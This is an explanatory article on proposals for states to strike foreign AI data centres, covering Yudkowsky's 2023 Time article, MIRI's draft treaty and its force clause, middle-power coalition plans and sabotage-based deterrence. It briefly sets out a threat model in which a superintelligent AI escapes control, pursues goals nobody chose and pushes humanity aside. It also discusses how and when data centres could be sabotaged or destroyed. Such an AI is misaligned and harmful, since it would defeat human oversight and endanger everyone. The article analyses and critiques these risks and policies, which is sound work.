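# Military strikes on foreign data centres as a response to AI risk: the proposals and the dispute over coalition action

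## What an AI data centre is and why anyone proposes attacking one

An AI data centre is a building or campus of buildings that houses specialised computer chips and the power and cooling they need. Companies use these sites to train AI models and run them for customers. Since 2023, some writers on AI risk have argued that states should be ready, as a last resort, to destroy such a site in another country if people there are using it to build a dangerously capable AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Californian non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought the idea to a wide audience with a March 2023 article in *Time* magazine. Others have since taken up the idea for quite different reasons, and many people think nobody should propose it.

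In this debate, a "strike" means a physical attack by a state's armed forces. Participants also discuss cyberattacks and covert sabotage, but don't call them strikes.

### Chips, power and size

A training run is a computation that produces an AI model by adjusting its many billions of internal numbers to fit a huge body of data. For the largest models, a run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so developers pack them close together. That many chips in one place use an enormous amount of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so the data centre needs a cooling plant. People in the field call computing power "compute" and measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. Because chips differ in speed, they usually give chip counts in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip.

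The most detailed public figures on AI data centres come from the research organisation Epoch AI, which counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre if they share an operator or an owner of the hardware. In late November 2026, its database listed Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, as the largest in the world. The site held the equivalent of about 1.475 million H100 chips and could supply its computing hardware with about 1,246 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

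These figures are outsiders' estimates, and they change over time. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from earlier the same month, ranked Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts, behind an Amazon site built for the AI company Anthropic. About four in five of the power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top few sites means little. The rate of growth is more informative. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin should reach roughly 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

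Data centres this large are hard to hide. Epoch AI's researchers study them without secret intelligence, using company announcements, building permits and satellite pictures, some of which anyone can buy. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes data centres as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. Iran had demonstrated that vulnerability in March 2026, when its drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East during a war unrelated to fears of superintelligence.

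Outsiders can see only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that its database covered 44% of it as of September 2026, and smaller sites are harder to find. A more serious problem for anyone considering a strike is that satellite images don't show what a building's chips are computing, and one site can run many jobs for many customers. Inference, the work of answering users' requests, appears to take a growing share of compute, according to Brookings, though forecasts disagree about whether it will overtake training. Some sites are also dual-use, serving both civilian and military users. A strike meant to stop one training run would therefore also destroy whatever else was in the building.

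Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Ownership is even more lopsided. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and it puts the share of all Chinese companies together at just over 5%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a large Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has roughly eighteen times that and is currently the largest site in the world, although much of the discussion about strikes has China as the target.

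### Two fears

The proposals rest on the claim that superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could kill everyone or give one state lasting dominance over the rest if developers build it with present methods. On this view, a project in one country endangers people in every other country, who have no say in it. A government can regulate a reckless company at home but has no such power over one abroad, which is why some people propose armed force.

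Those are two separate fears, however, and they support different policies.

One risk is loss of control, which Barnett and Scher (2025) describe in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI. They argue that AI companies are openly trying to build systems that outperform people at most mental work, and that many experts expect them to succeed within years. They also argue that these companies understand little about how their systems work inside and have no robust way to steer them. They conclude that a system much more capable than people would probably pursue goals nobody chose, push humanity aside, and most likely cause its extinction. They call this the default outcome, meaning what happens if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it.

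MIRI's *Summary* of a draft treaty that its staff published in November 2025 applies the warning to anyone who builds ASI, anywhere. On this view, an American superintelligence would be as deadly as a Chinese one, whatever its builders intended. The warning assumes "present methods", so this case for strikes would lapse if researchers found a reliable way to steer such systems. Many people already doubt one step or another of the argument, and Barnett and Scher grant that there may be no consensus yet on the need for a halt.

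Dominance by a rival is a different worry, because the AI does exactly what its owners want and the danger comes from the owners. This danger could also arise earlier, with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. A state that could run millions of copies of a competent engineer or military planner might gain an irreversible lead. But *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that AGI would not automatically turn into geopolitical power.

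People who fear losing control of AI want every country to stop, including their own, while those who fear a rival's dominance want the rival to stop but have no reason to stop at home, and may well want to go faster. Barnett and Scher examine such a plan, in which a US government project races ahead and takes control of AI development worldwide. They rate its risks of loss of control, war and permanent authoritarian rule as high, but a reader who fears only a Chinese victory could see the plan as the solution.

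The difference also changes what a government can offer when it threatens another. Only a government that has halted its own work can say "we stopped, so can you," because a threat from one that is still racing amounts to a demand that the other side lose.

In practice, the fear of losing control of AI mixes with the fear of a rival's dominance. A country that expects to lose the race might back a universal halt even if it doesn't believe machines could escape control. A proposal justified by the risk of human extinction is mostly about dominance if it exempts laboratories in the proposer's own country.

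### The ladder of responses

The usual proposal is to start with diplomacy, then escalate to sanctions, controls on chips, cyber sabotage and finally military strikes. Hardly anyone proposes strikes as a first step.

Governments are already trying diplomacy. The United States and China agreed in late September 2026 to hold what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the dialogue now existed and that the two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. That aim is modest, and the experts in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the American state broadcaster VOA, expected some arrangement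 for notifying incidents but no comprehensive deal on governing AI. One of them, the former National Security Council official Chris McGuire, thought the September results might already be close to the limit of what relations between the two countries would allow.

The next step is sanctions, such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans. MIRI lists these, along with appeals to the UN Security Council, among the measures a state could take against a country or company trying to build ASI.

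Chip controls limit access to the hardware itself, which is possible because the supply chain is so narrow. As MIRI points out, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. The United States already restricts chip exports to China as part of the two countries' rivalry. Such restrictions reduce the number of chips a determined state can get, but they do not cut off its supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main domestic supplier, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It also estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of all the compute China had.

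Cyber sabotage damages a project through its software or networks. It is attractive because the attacker can deny it and it need not kill anyone. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, thinks such an attack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. He ranks missiles and bombs last, as the option with the most risk of escalation.

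MIRI puts the measures in much the same order, although its purpose is a universal ban and Stokes's subject is competition with China. The draft treaty calls the whole set, from sanctions up to military force, "Protective Actions". MIRI would permit force only in an emergency or after a state had exhausted the alternatives. The order is a preference, so a government that believed a rival was days from finishing an ASI could treat that as an emergency and go straight to military force.

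In judging whether a strike is defensive, lawyers distinguish pre-emptive force, used against an attack that is about to happen, from preventive force, used against a danger that may arise later. Many of the strikes under discussion look preventive, because a training run is a computation and starting one does not launch an attack. MIRI, however, writes of states acting "preemptively" against artificial superintelligence (ASI) projects.

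### Who would strike, and on whose authority

Unilateral action is force that one state uses on its own judgement and authority. Coalition action is force that several states use together, or that one of them uses under terms the others have agreed. A strike by one country's aircraft would therefore be coalition action if it was carried out under rules that a whole alliance had signed, and unilateral if that country's president had decided on it alone.

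MIRI proposes a treaty coalition led by the great powers. The United States and China would sign first and govern the agreement between them, and other states would join later as parties to the treaty. The treaty wouldn't bind non-parties, the states that stay out, which is a problem because ASI is supposed to be dangerous wherever it is built.

A coalition of middle powers, meaning states with real economic or military weight other than the United States and China, would leave out those two leaders, at least at first. Given where the chips are, it would be trying to restrain countries with far more compute than its own members have. The United States and China also have nuclear weapons.

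A state can sabotage a rival's AI project without a treaty. One view is that governments will do this for their own security whether or not anyone approves, and that the threat of sabotage may itself slow everyone down. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), whose name echoes the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Barnett and Scher call the same situation "Threat of Sabotage" and worry that it stays stable only while states can observe and interfere with one another's projects. Both are probably easy now, when frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change.

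Some opponents of all three share the fear of ASI but think that calling for strikes does harm, while others think the danger is overblown. An objection that comes up early, and that TechRadar raised against Stokes's report, is that if the United States may bomb a Chinese data centre to protect itself, the same reasoning would allow China to bomb an American one.

By the end of November 2026, no government appeared to have publicly adopted a policy of striking foreign data centres over AI risk. No state has signed MIRI's draft treaty. CNAS, a think tank, recommends that American officials run a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Armed forces write contingency plans in secret, so the lack of a public policy is little evidence of what military planners may have considered.

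## Strikes as the last resort of a treaty led by the great powers

Yudkowsky wrote his March 2023 article in *Time* in reply to an open letter calling for a six-month pause on large AI projects. He argued that six months was far too short, because learning to make superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years and a failure at the first real attempt would leave nobody alive to try again. He asked for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track all chip sales and cap the compute anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

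He wrote that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a computing cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban. He also wanted diplomats to make it explicit that nuclear-armed allies would run some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

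Some readers took this as a call to drop nuclear bombs on countries that refused to sign. Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that he had meant conventional weapons, and that he thought the taboo on using nuclear weapons first still made sense. The nuclear danger he had in mind was retaliation by the other side. He maintained that the coalition should destroy the data centre even if the country that owns it has nuclear weapons and threatens to use them.

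Yudkowsky also explained why governments should announce this in advance. Suppose Britain, the United States and China become convinced that large training runs could wipe out their own people, and Russia starts building a large cluster. The three would attack it even if they knew that Russia would answer with nuclear weapons. The worst outcome would be for Russia to think they were bluffing, and he blames this sort of uncertainty for the start of both world wars. As he points out, the reasoning holds even if the three governments are wrong about AI, since Russia needs to know what they will do. This is a decent argument for announcing the policy once a government has adopted it, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to adopt it.

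Yudkowsky concedes to his critics that most treaties, including those against the spread of nuclear weapons, bind only the states that sign them, and that an alliance that declared its intent to strike a non-signatory would be doing something extraordinary. He wants such an alliance because he thinks a plan that needed every country's signature would be impossible. One precedent he offers is Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. He also wrote that he did not expect anyone to adopt his proposal.

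Eliezer Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book written with Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI. The book's website has a full draft treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In their notes, the drafters call narrowly targeted air strikes a last resort after all other diplomacy has failed, but insist that states keep the option. They also admit that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law.

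### Why start with the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI's Technical Governance Team have since produced a more developed version of this proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if only the United States paused, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused without restraining anyone else, the gain would probably be a couple of years. They think neither pause would be long enough, because the research needed to make superintelligence safe could take decades.

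If one superintelligence anywhere would kill everyone, the case for force follows fairly quickly. A ban needs some way to deal with a government that keeps training despite arguments and sanctions. Without force, other countries can only hope that its project fails. MIRI adds that governments which come to believe in the danger may attack such projects whether or not a treaty exists. A treaty at least gives them other things to try first, such as inspections and a procedure for disputes, and it limits otherwise unlimited attacks. The two leading powers would also be asking other countries to accept only what they had already accepted themselves.

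The argument depends heavily on that premise, and Scher and colleagues don't claim to be certain of it. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and argue that even this is far too high to accept. That may be right, but a government would have to weigh the danger it was removing against the war it might start, and whether to strike is a much less obvious decision at 10% than at 99%.

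MIRI also does not expect anyone to sign the full text soon. Scher and colleagues outline what they call a hypothetical path in stages. The first stage would be a joint declaration and some sharing of information, the second would be secure channels between officials in Washington and Beijing, the third would be negotiations on binding limits, and the fourth would be the agreement itself, with its provisions on force. The incident channel that the American and Chinese governments began setting up in November 2026 looks like a small part of the second stage.

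### What the agreement would ban

Scher and colleagues' central limit is a ban on any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. They would cap further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. States would also have to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, roughly half a million dollars' worth of chips, into declared buildings that inspectors can visit. Yudkowsky and Soares are stricter in their book, where the cluster size they treat as clearly safe is eight H100-equivalents.

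The agreement also restricts research. The drafters concede that this is normally a bad idea, but they include it because better algorithms weaken the compute limits. Historically, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that trend continues, a training run at the limit in late 2026 would produce a model about as capable as one trained with three times as much computation in late 2025, when the team published the draft.

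These limits are low even by the standards of 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January of that year, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. By the middle of the year, according to *A Draft of a Treaty*, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

The low limit matters for strikes because Article II defines any AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its developers say it is for. A country that trained a chatbot of early-2025 quality without permission would therefore count as trying to build a machine that could destroy humanity. The definition is based on the training limits because inspectors can measure the number of operations, whereas they can't see a developer's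 intentions, which are easy to lie about. But this means that evidence of a fairly ordinary training run can open the way to the use of force.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that moving chips into declared buildings would make the chips easier to destroy if a party persisted in violating the treaty. Its precedent is the Iran nuclear deal, under which Iran kept its working centrifuges at two sites, Natanz and Fordow. Israel and the United States struck both in June 2025. The paper cites this as proof that consolidation limits a state's ability to break out. A government deciding whether to sign might instead conclude that consolidation would expose its chips to attack.

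### Article XII, clause by clause

Article XII contains the rules on force. In its first paragraph, the parties declare that the development of ASI anywhere threatens them all. They base their right to respond on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers self-defence, and add that the speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action, which is a contested reading of the Charter.

The second paragraph of Article XII allows a state to act when there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is conducting activities aimed at ASI in breach of the agreement's main prohibitions, or imminently intends to. This applies even to states that have not joined the agreement. The breach can involve training, undeclared chips or forbidden research. The action has to be necessary and proportionate, and it should be a last resort. Milder measures, from sanctions to an appeal to the UN Security Council,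 come first except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". The article does not define credible evidence or an emergency, and it sets no minimum time for the milder measures to work.

Once those conditions hold, paragraph three permits cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips, military action to disable or destroy AI hardware, and the physical disabling of facilities that directly support AI development. Paragraph four requires the attacker to minimise harm to civilians and essential services, but this duty applies only "wherever practical" and is "subject to mission requirements".

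The next three paragraphs are meant to keep a strike limited. Paragraph five bans permanent occupation and rules out using the article as a pretext for taking territory or resources, overthrowing a government or pursuing wider military aims. Under paragraph six, the attacker must publish a statement that explains the strike's purpose, identifies the targeted activities and assets, sets the conditions for stopping and promises to stop once they are met. The attacker can delay publication until security permits, so the statement may come after the strike. Under paragraph seven, the action ends when the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased, the other side verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips, or the attacker decides for itself that the threat has passed.

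In paragraph eight, the parties agree not to regard a measured Protective Action as a provocation, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. They also agree that an action meeting the requirements is neither aggression nor a justification for using force. China would be promising in advance not to retaliate if the United States destroyed a Chinese data centre within these rules, and the United States would be promising the same to China.

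The Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that a state acted unnecessarily, disproportionately or against the wrong target, it can order extra monitoring of that state, make it give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against it.

### Who decides

None of the nine paragraphs requires a vote before a strike. The key wording is "a State Party may undertake Protective Actions", in the singular, so one government can assess the intelligence, conclude that the time for sanctions has run out, choose the weapon and use it. The council considers the matter afterwards. This is still coalition action in the sense that the other members agreed to the terms beforehand, but in practice the treaty allows individual members to use force on their own judgement.

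One argument for letting states strike without the council's approval is that any council member could otherwise protect its own project, or an ally's, by voting no. The UN Security Council has had that problem for eighty years. Speed also matters. In a dispute between parties, the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and Scher and colleagues hope this is quick enough for the others to wait for a ruling. They don't require anyone to wait, because they think no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security.

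The precedents given for Article XII are a poor fit for a clause that lets states use force without collective authorisation. The first, Chapter VII of the UN Charter, gives the power to authorise force to the Security Council, a collective body, and Article XII leaves that step out. The others include the sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the 2025 air strikes and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that states sometimes act this way, but not that other states would sign a treaty agreeing to it.

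The rules for the review differ between the web draft and the later version by Scher and colleagues. The later version keeps the wording of Article XII almost unchanged but greatly changes the body that supervises it.

| | Web draft | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 seats: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, with room for others later |
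| How it decides | By majority on most matters | By consensus, so each member has a veto |
| Short-notice inspection of a suspected site | A majority of the council approves | Every council member must agree |
| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency's silence for 30 days counts as consent | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both consent in writing |
| After a Protective Action | The council reviews it and reports to a conference of all parties | The council reviews it |

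The drafting is still rough in places. *Article XII*, as published on its own web page, uses two different acronyms for the supervising agency.

The later version moves to consensus for inspections, so the United States would need China's agreement to send inspectors into a suspicious building but could bomb it without anyone's agreement. A state that wanted to inspect a site before striking it would therefore face a higher procedural hurdle than one that struck without inspecting.

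Consensus also weakens the review. If the United States destroyed a data centre because of bad intelligence, eight of the fifteen council members could find the strike unnecessary under the web draft. In the later version, that finding would apparently need an American vote, since Article III makes no exception for a member whose own conduct is in question. The council could condemn a strike by a smaller country, but the two governments that could block a verdict are also the ones best able to carry out a strike.

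Scher and colleagues made the change to reflect where power over AI lies and to limit the number of states that must agree before the rules can change. They have a point, because the United States and China would be reluctant to join a treaty that let a fifteen-member council overrule them, even though such a council would look fairer to everyone else. But the version that the great powers might accept also restrains them least.

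### The comparison with wartime alliances

To explain why two rivals would agree to the treaty, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares it to a defensive military coalition, which states form to defeat an urgent outside threat, often with partners they dislike. Athens and Sparta were competing to lead Greece when they joined forces against the Persian invasion in 481 BC. Venice and Spain fought the Ottomans together in 1571, though each wanted to dominate the Mediterranean. Churchill, a fierce lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Hitler attacked it. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan, and in the 2010s the United States and Iran both fought the Islamic State in Iraq.

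The analogy helps answer the claim that Washington and Beijing distrust each other too much to cooperate, since states with worse relations have done so. It also puts the cost of halting AI development in perspective. The Second World War took more than 40% of annual American output at its peak, and MIRI expects a halt to cost much less.

MIRI concedes that critics could call the AI threat unclear, not external, or impossible to defeat. The objection that it isn't external is hard to dismiss, because the states most able to build a superintelligence are the leading members of the proposed coalition. Athens and Sparta, by contrast, allied against Persia, a threat that neither was tempted to create itself. A halt on superintelligence might also have to last for decades, while the longest-lived alliance on MIRI's list, between the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, lasted ten years and ended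 in a return to civil war. If the halt worked, the members would have to maintain it without ever seeing the threat they had united against.

The essay and the treaty also seem to disagree about whether deterrence can work. The essay describes a plausible future in which one of the two great powers is fairly sure that superintelligence would be fatal and the other has serious doubts about going ahead, but other governments and companies still want to build it, some because they expect unlimited wealth and power. MIRI argues that deterrence would fail against these actors because they believe too strongly in the rewards, so the coalition has to make building superintelligence impossible. Yet in their notes on Article XII, Scher and colleagues call the deterrence regime "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". They say military action must remain available to deter even the actors the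 essay considers beyond deterrence, those who wrongly think that a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them.

Perhaps both can be right if "deterrence" can mean either threatening to punish a leader or threatening to destroy his project before it succeeds. A leader who expects superintelligence to make him all-powerful won't care much about later punishment, but he may still decide against spending billions on a data centre that he expects to lose before it finishes its work. The second kind of threat depends on the coalition being able and willing to carry it out every time. It would also fail against anyone who thought he could finish first or hide the project.

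If the essay is right that some actors will try regardless, the coalition should expect to use Article XII. Strikes would be a last resort in that other measures would come first, but they would not necessarily be rare.

### States that stay outside

The obvious objection to the treaty is that some countries won't join, a problem MIRI discusses at more length than many of its critics do. Monitoring even a harmless non-member costs money. Members could secretly move forbidden research to such a country, and since few people can advance frontier AI, a handful of emigrating researchers could matter a lot. Companies outside the treaty could undercut those in member countries. Worst of all, a country that thought it was close to superintelligence might rush to build it. Members that had their own chips and weren't sure they could stop that country could then abandon the agreement and join the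 race.

MIRI's answer is mostly about hardware. A country without large numbers of advanced chips can't complete a frontier training run in a reasonable time. The supply chain for those chips depends on a few designers, chip factories and machine makers, and on three companies from South Korea and the United States that dominate the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. If China, the United States and their close allies all belonged to the coalition, almost nobody outside it could make state-of-the-art AI hardware. The chips already outside would wear out or become obsolete. Non-parties couldn't rent the coalition's chips for forbidden work, because monitors would check how those chips were being used.

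Members would also get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer countries would get technical help and have part of their costs covered. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and other trade restrictions. Members would make it illegal for their citizens to help with banned research anywhere, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. Strikes would be the last resort after these measures. According to MIRI, a coalition of chip-producing states would rarely face a holdout that had anything worth striking.

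The strongest part of the case is that partial adoption can suffice if the countries that join include those with the chips. This answers the simple objection that partial adoption is not enough. MIRI calls it vital that countries with very large stocks of advanced chips join. The argument therefore works if the holdout is a small or mid-sized country, but it is weak if the holdout is the United States or China.

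MIRI says that the ideal level of adherence is at least that of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining that treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving it. Scher and colleagues mention all four cases, and write that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. By that standard, a superintelligence treaty with the same record would fail completely, even though the record counts as a success for nuclear weapons.

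Better algorithms could also weaken the chip controls. If research outside the coalition kept up the historical pace, a result that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 41 in five years, few enough to fit in an ordinary building. MIRI thinks a country with little compute would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. That seems reasonable, since the historical pace came from a large worldwide field with plenty of hardware for experiments. But it also means the chip controls would only delay such a country.

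A state that withdraws from the agreement must give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. It remains subject to Article XII after it leaves. Scher and colleagues admit that this is hard to enforce, citing North Korea as the example. Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and many governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept the rules without signing, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

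### A training run outside the agreement

Suppose a country that has never joined the treaty owns a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about an eighth the size of the large Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia. It starts a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of this size would pass the limit in 1.2 days, assuming the chips run at their full rated speed. At half that speed, the rate Scher and colleagues use to estimate training costs, the cluster would pass the limit in a little over two days and finish the run in about 234 days.

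The agreement's members would first have to detect a training run in a country outside it. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are doing, so evidence of the run would more likely come from a defector or from intelligence work. Members would offer whistleblowers asylum and would encourage, but not require, one another to spy on non-parties. They could also ask the country for an explanation, but it would not have to answer or allow an inspection.

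Suppose the United States obtains internal documents and judges them credible. It doesn't need to prove that the country behind the training run wants superintelligence, because Article II presumes this from the run's size. With seven months to act, the United States can't easily claim an emergency, so the milder measures come first. Members restrict trade and assets, refuse visas and appeal to the Security Council. A permanent member may veto any resolution there, but that doesn't stop the process, because Article XII calls for an appeal but doesn't require it to succeed.

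By the fourth month the run is still going. The United States tries cyber sabotage, which fails, and concludes that only force will work. American aircraft destroy the chips, and the United States publishes a statement of its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. The other members have promised not to retaliate or to obstruct reasonable measures against non-parties. The country that lost its data centre has made no such promises and may respond however it can. Some weeks later the Executive Council, where the United States holds one of the two votes, meets to review the strike.

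If the same country had 100,000 chips, the run would take about 23 days, and sanctions rarely change a government's mind that quickly. At a site the size of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, it would take less than two days. An attacker could fairly call either case time-sensitive and skip the earlier steps, so the requirement to try other measures first would constrain an attacker least at the largest sites. A more ambitious run would take longer and leave more time for diplomacy. But nobody knows how much training is too much, so the government deciding how long to wait would have to guess.

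## Coalitions of middle powers against the leading AI states

MIRI's treaty needs the United States and China to sign first, and it offers little if either refuses. Some writers assume that at least one will refuse, and think the rest of the world could form its own coalition to stop an American or Chinese ASI project.

There are two detailed plans of this kind. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a paper from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, relies mostly on trade and proposes force only in extreme cases. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (2026) gives the leading role to France, Britain and the European Union. Its last step is missile strikes on data centres, and it openly discusses what it would mean to hit American ones.

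### Losing either way

The case for the first plan comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025). The paper assumes that AI systems come to do most AI research. The state with the best AI would then also improve its AI fastest, so its lead would keep growing until it had a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to prevail over everyone else. The paper predicts that the superpowers will race for this advantage unless states agree to prevent anyone from gaining it, and it describes three ways the race could end. One superpower could permanently dominate the world. A superpower could lose control of its AI, with human extinction as a likely result. Or a superpower that saw itself losing could attack the leader's project before it was too late, starting a major war.

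A middle power does badly in all three cases. If a superpower's project fails through loss of control, the middle power's people die with everyone else. If the project succeeds, they live under a state they can no longer resist. Weaker countries usually pick a strong ally and hope it wins, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the ally must build ASI first, keep control of it, avoid war with its rivals and then choose to respect the smaller country's sovereignty. Even if each of those had an independent 70% chance, the chance of all four would be only about one in four.

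A middle power with no serious AI project of its own has reason to stop the leading states whether it fears AI itself or the states that control it. A coalition is therefore easier to imagine, because its members don't have to agree on which danger is real.

The case for a coalition depends on the leader gaining a runaway lead. The authors accept that the future becomes much harder to predict if AI progress levels off before machines can automate research. Middle powers would still have problems in that case, such as losing diplomatic leverage when foreign companies automate their economies, but those are poor reasons to confront a superpower. A government that expected followers to keep copying the leader within a few months would also have little reason to join a coalition.

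### From export controls to self-defence

The Conjecture and ControlAI plan takes its inspection system from elsewhere and suggests Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft as one option. It adds a way to pressure countries into accepting such a system when the most important ones don't want it.

Members would promise to stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to non-members and to restrict imports of non-members' AI services. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are the precedents for these trade restrictions. If a country outside the system moved on to more dangerous research, members would tighten the export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally cut the country off from their economies altogether.

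The agreement would set out in advance which kinds of research trigger which penalty, and all members would act at once. A superpower could then foresee the penalty for each further step. Acting together is also supposed to spread any retaliation across the members, so that no country faces the United States or China alone.

These measures would take effect only once the signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, a government could sign to show that it was willing to act, without yet provoking a superpower or paying for sanctions too weak to work.

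The population condition is harder to meet than the GDP condition. A fifth of humanity is more than 1.6 billion people. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together easily pass the GDP condition but have fewer than 800 million people. The coalition would therefore need India or several other very populous countries, and these would have to worry enough about ASI to give up trade with the United States or China.

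A self-defence clause would permit members to use force without requiring it. They would recognise the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and in extreme cases each could claim the right to defend itself. The clause is less specific than MIRI's Article XII, which openly names military operations, but its obvious use is a strike on a data centre. States justify attacks as self-defence, and according to the proposal, economic isolation may fail against a superpower that thinks ASI is within reach.

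The authors hope this will never be necessary. As the coalition grew, joining would become more attractive and staying out more damaging. At some point either superpower could greatly harm its rival by joining, and the last one outside would face the rest of the world alone. If this happened early enough, diplomacy and trade might be sufficient. But Alex Amadori, one of the authors, wrote in an online discussion that he would be surprised if the coalition came together so quickly that it never needed any of its penalties.

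### Multi-sovereign deterrence

The European plan builds on MAIM, the thesis that rivals will sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Under the plan, many states would be able to carry out such sabotage, instead of one or two, and this ability would support a permanent institution.

That institution is the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. States would move most of the compute used for frontier AI into a few sites under its supervision, where it would develop AI on behalf of all its members. The model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of recent enemies under a common authority. France proposed it in May 1950, and its institutions were working by the summer of 1952.

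Members could stop the organisation's work in two ways. First, a minority of them could vote to trigger a remote off-switch. The suggested threshold is about 30%, high enough to prevent a handful of states from abusing the switch and low enough that a majority couldn't protect a dangerous project. Second, in extreme cases, any member with the means could attack the computing sites on its own, without a vote. The sites would be far from cities to limit deaths from a strike.

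Under this plan, members could still strike a member that left and kept its chips. If one government or faction took control of the organisation, the others could also use strikes to destroy the machines.

The United States and China have no obvious reason to hand over their chips, so under the proposal European states would pressure them to do so. The coalition would start small, perhaps with the largest European economies or just Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea could also join, as eventually could both superpowers. Meanwhile, France and Britain would make their nuclear forces harder to disable, and the coalition would try to persuade other governments that building AI past certain thresholds outside a common framework threatens everyone.

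European governments would also announce in advance what might make them intervene. One trigger would be AI that does a substantial share of AI research outside the common framework. Others are vaguer, such as a country disclosing too little about how it uses its compute, or gaining a lead that others could no longer reverse. The responses would range from trade restrictions, through cyberattacks and other sabotage, to missile strikes.

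The author wants the thresholds to stay partly ambiguous, as nuclear powers often leave theirs, because a government that draws an exact line must act when someone crosses it or lose credibility. This is almost the opposite of the Conjecture and ControlAI plan, which ties a known penalty to each red line, and far from Yudkowsky's view that the target must never suspect a bluff. The target can see that ambiguity gives a European president room to back down.

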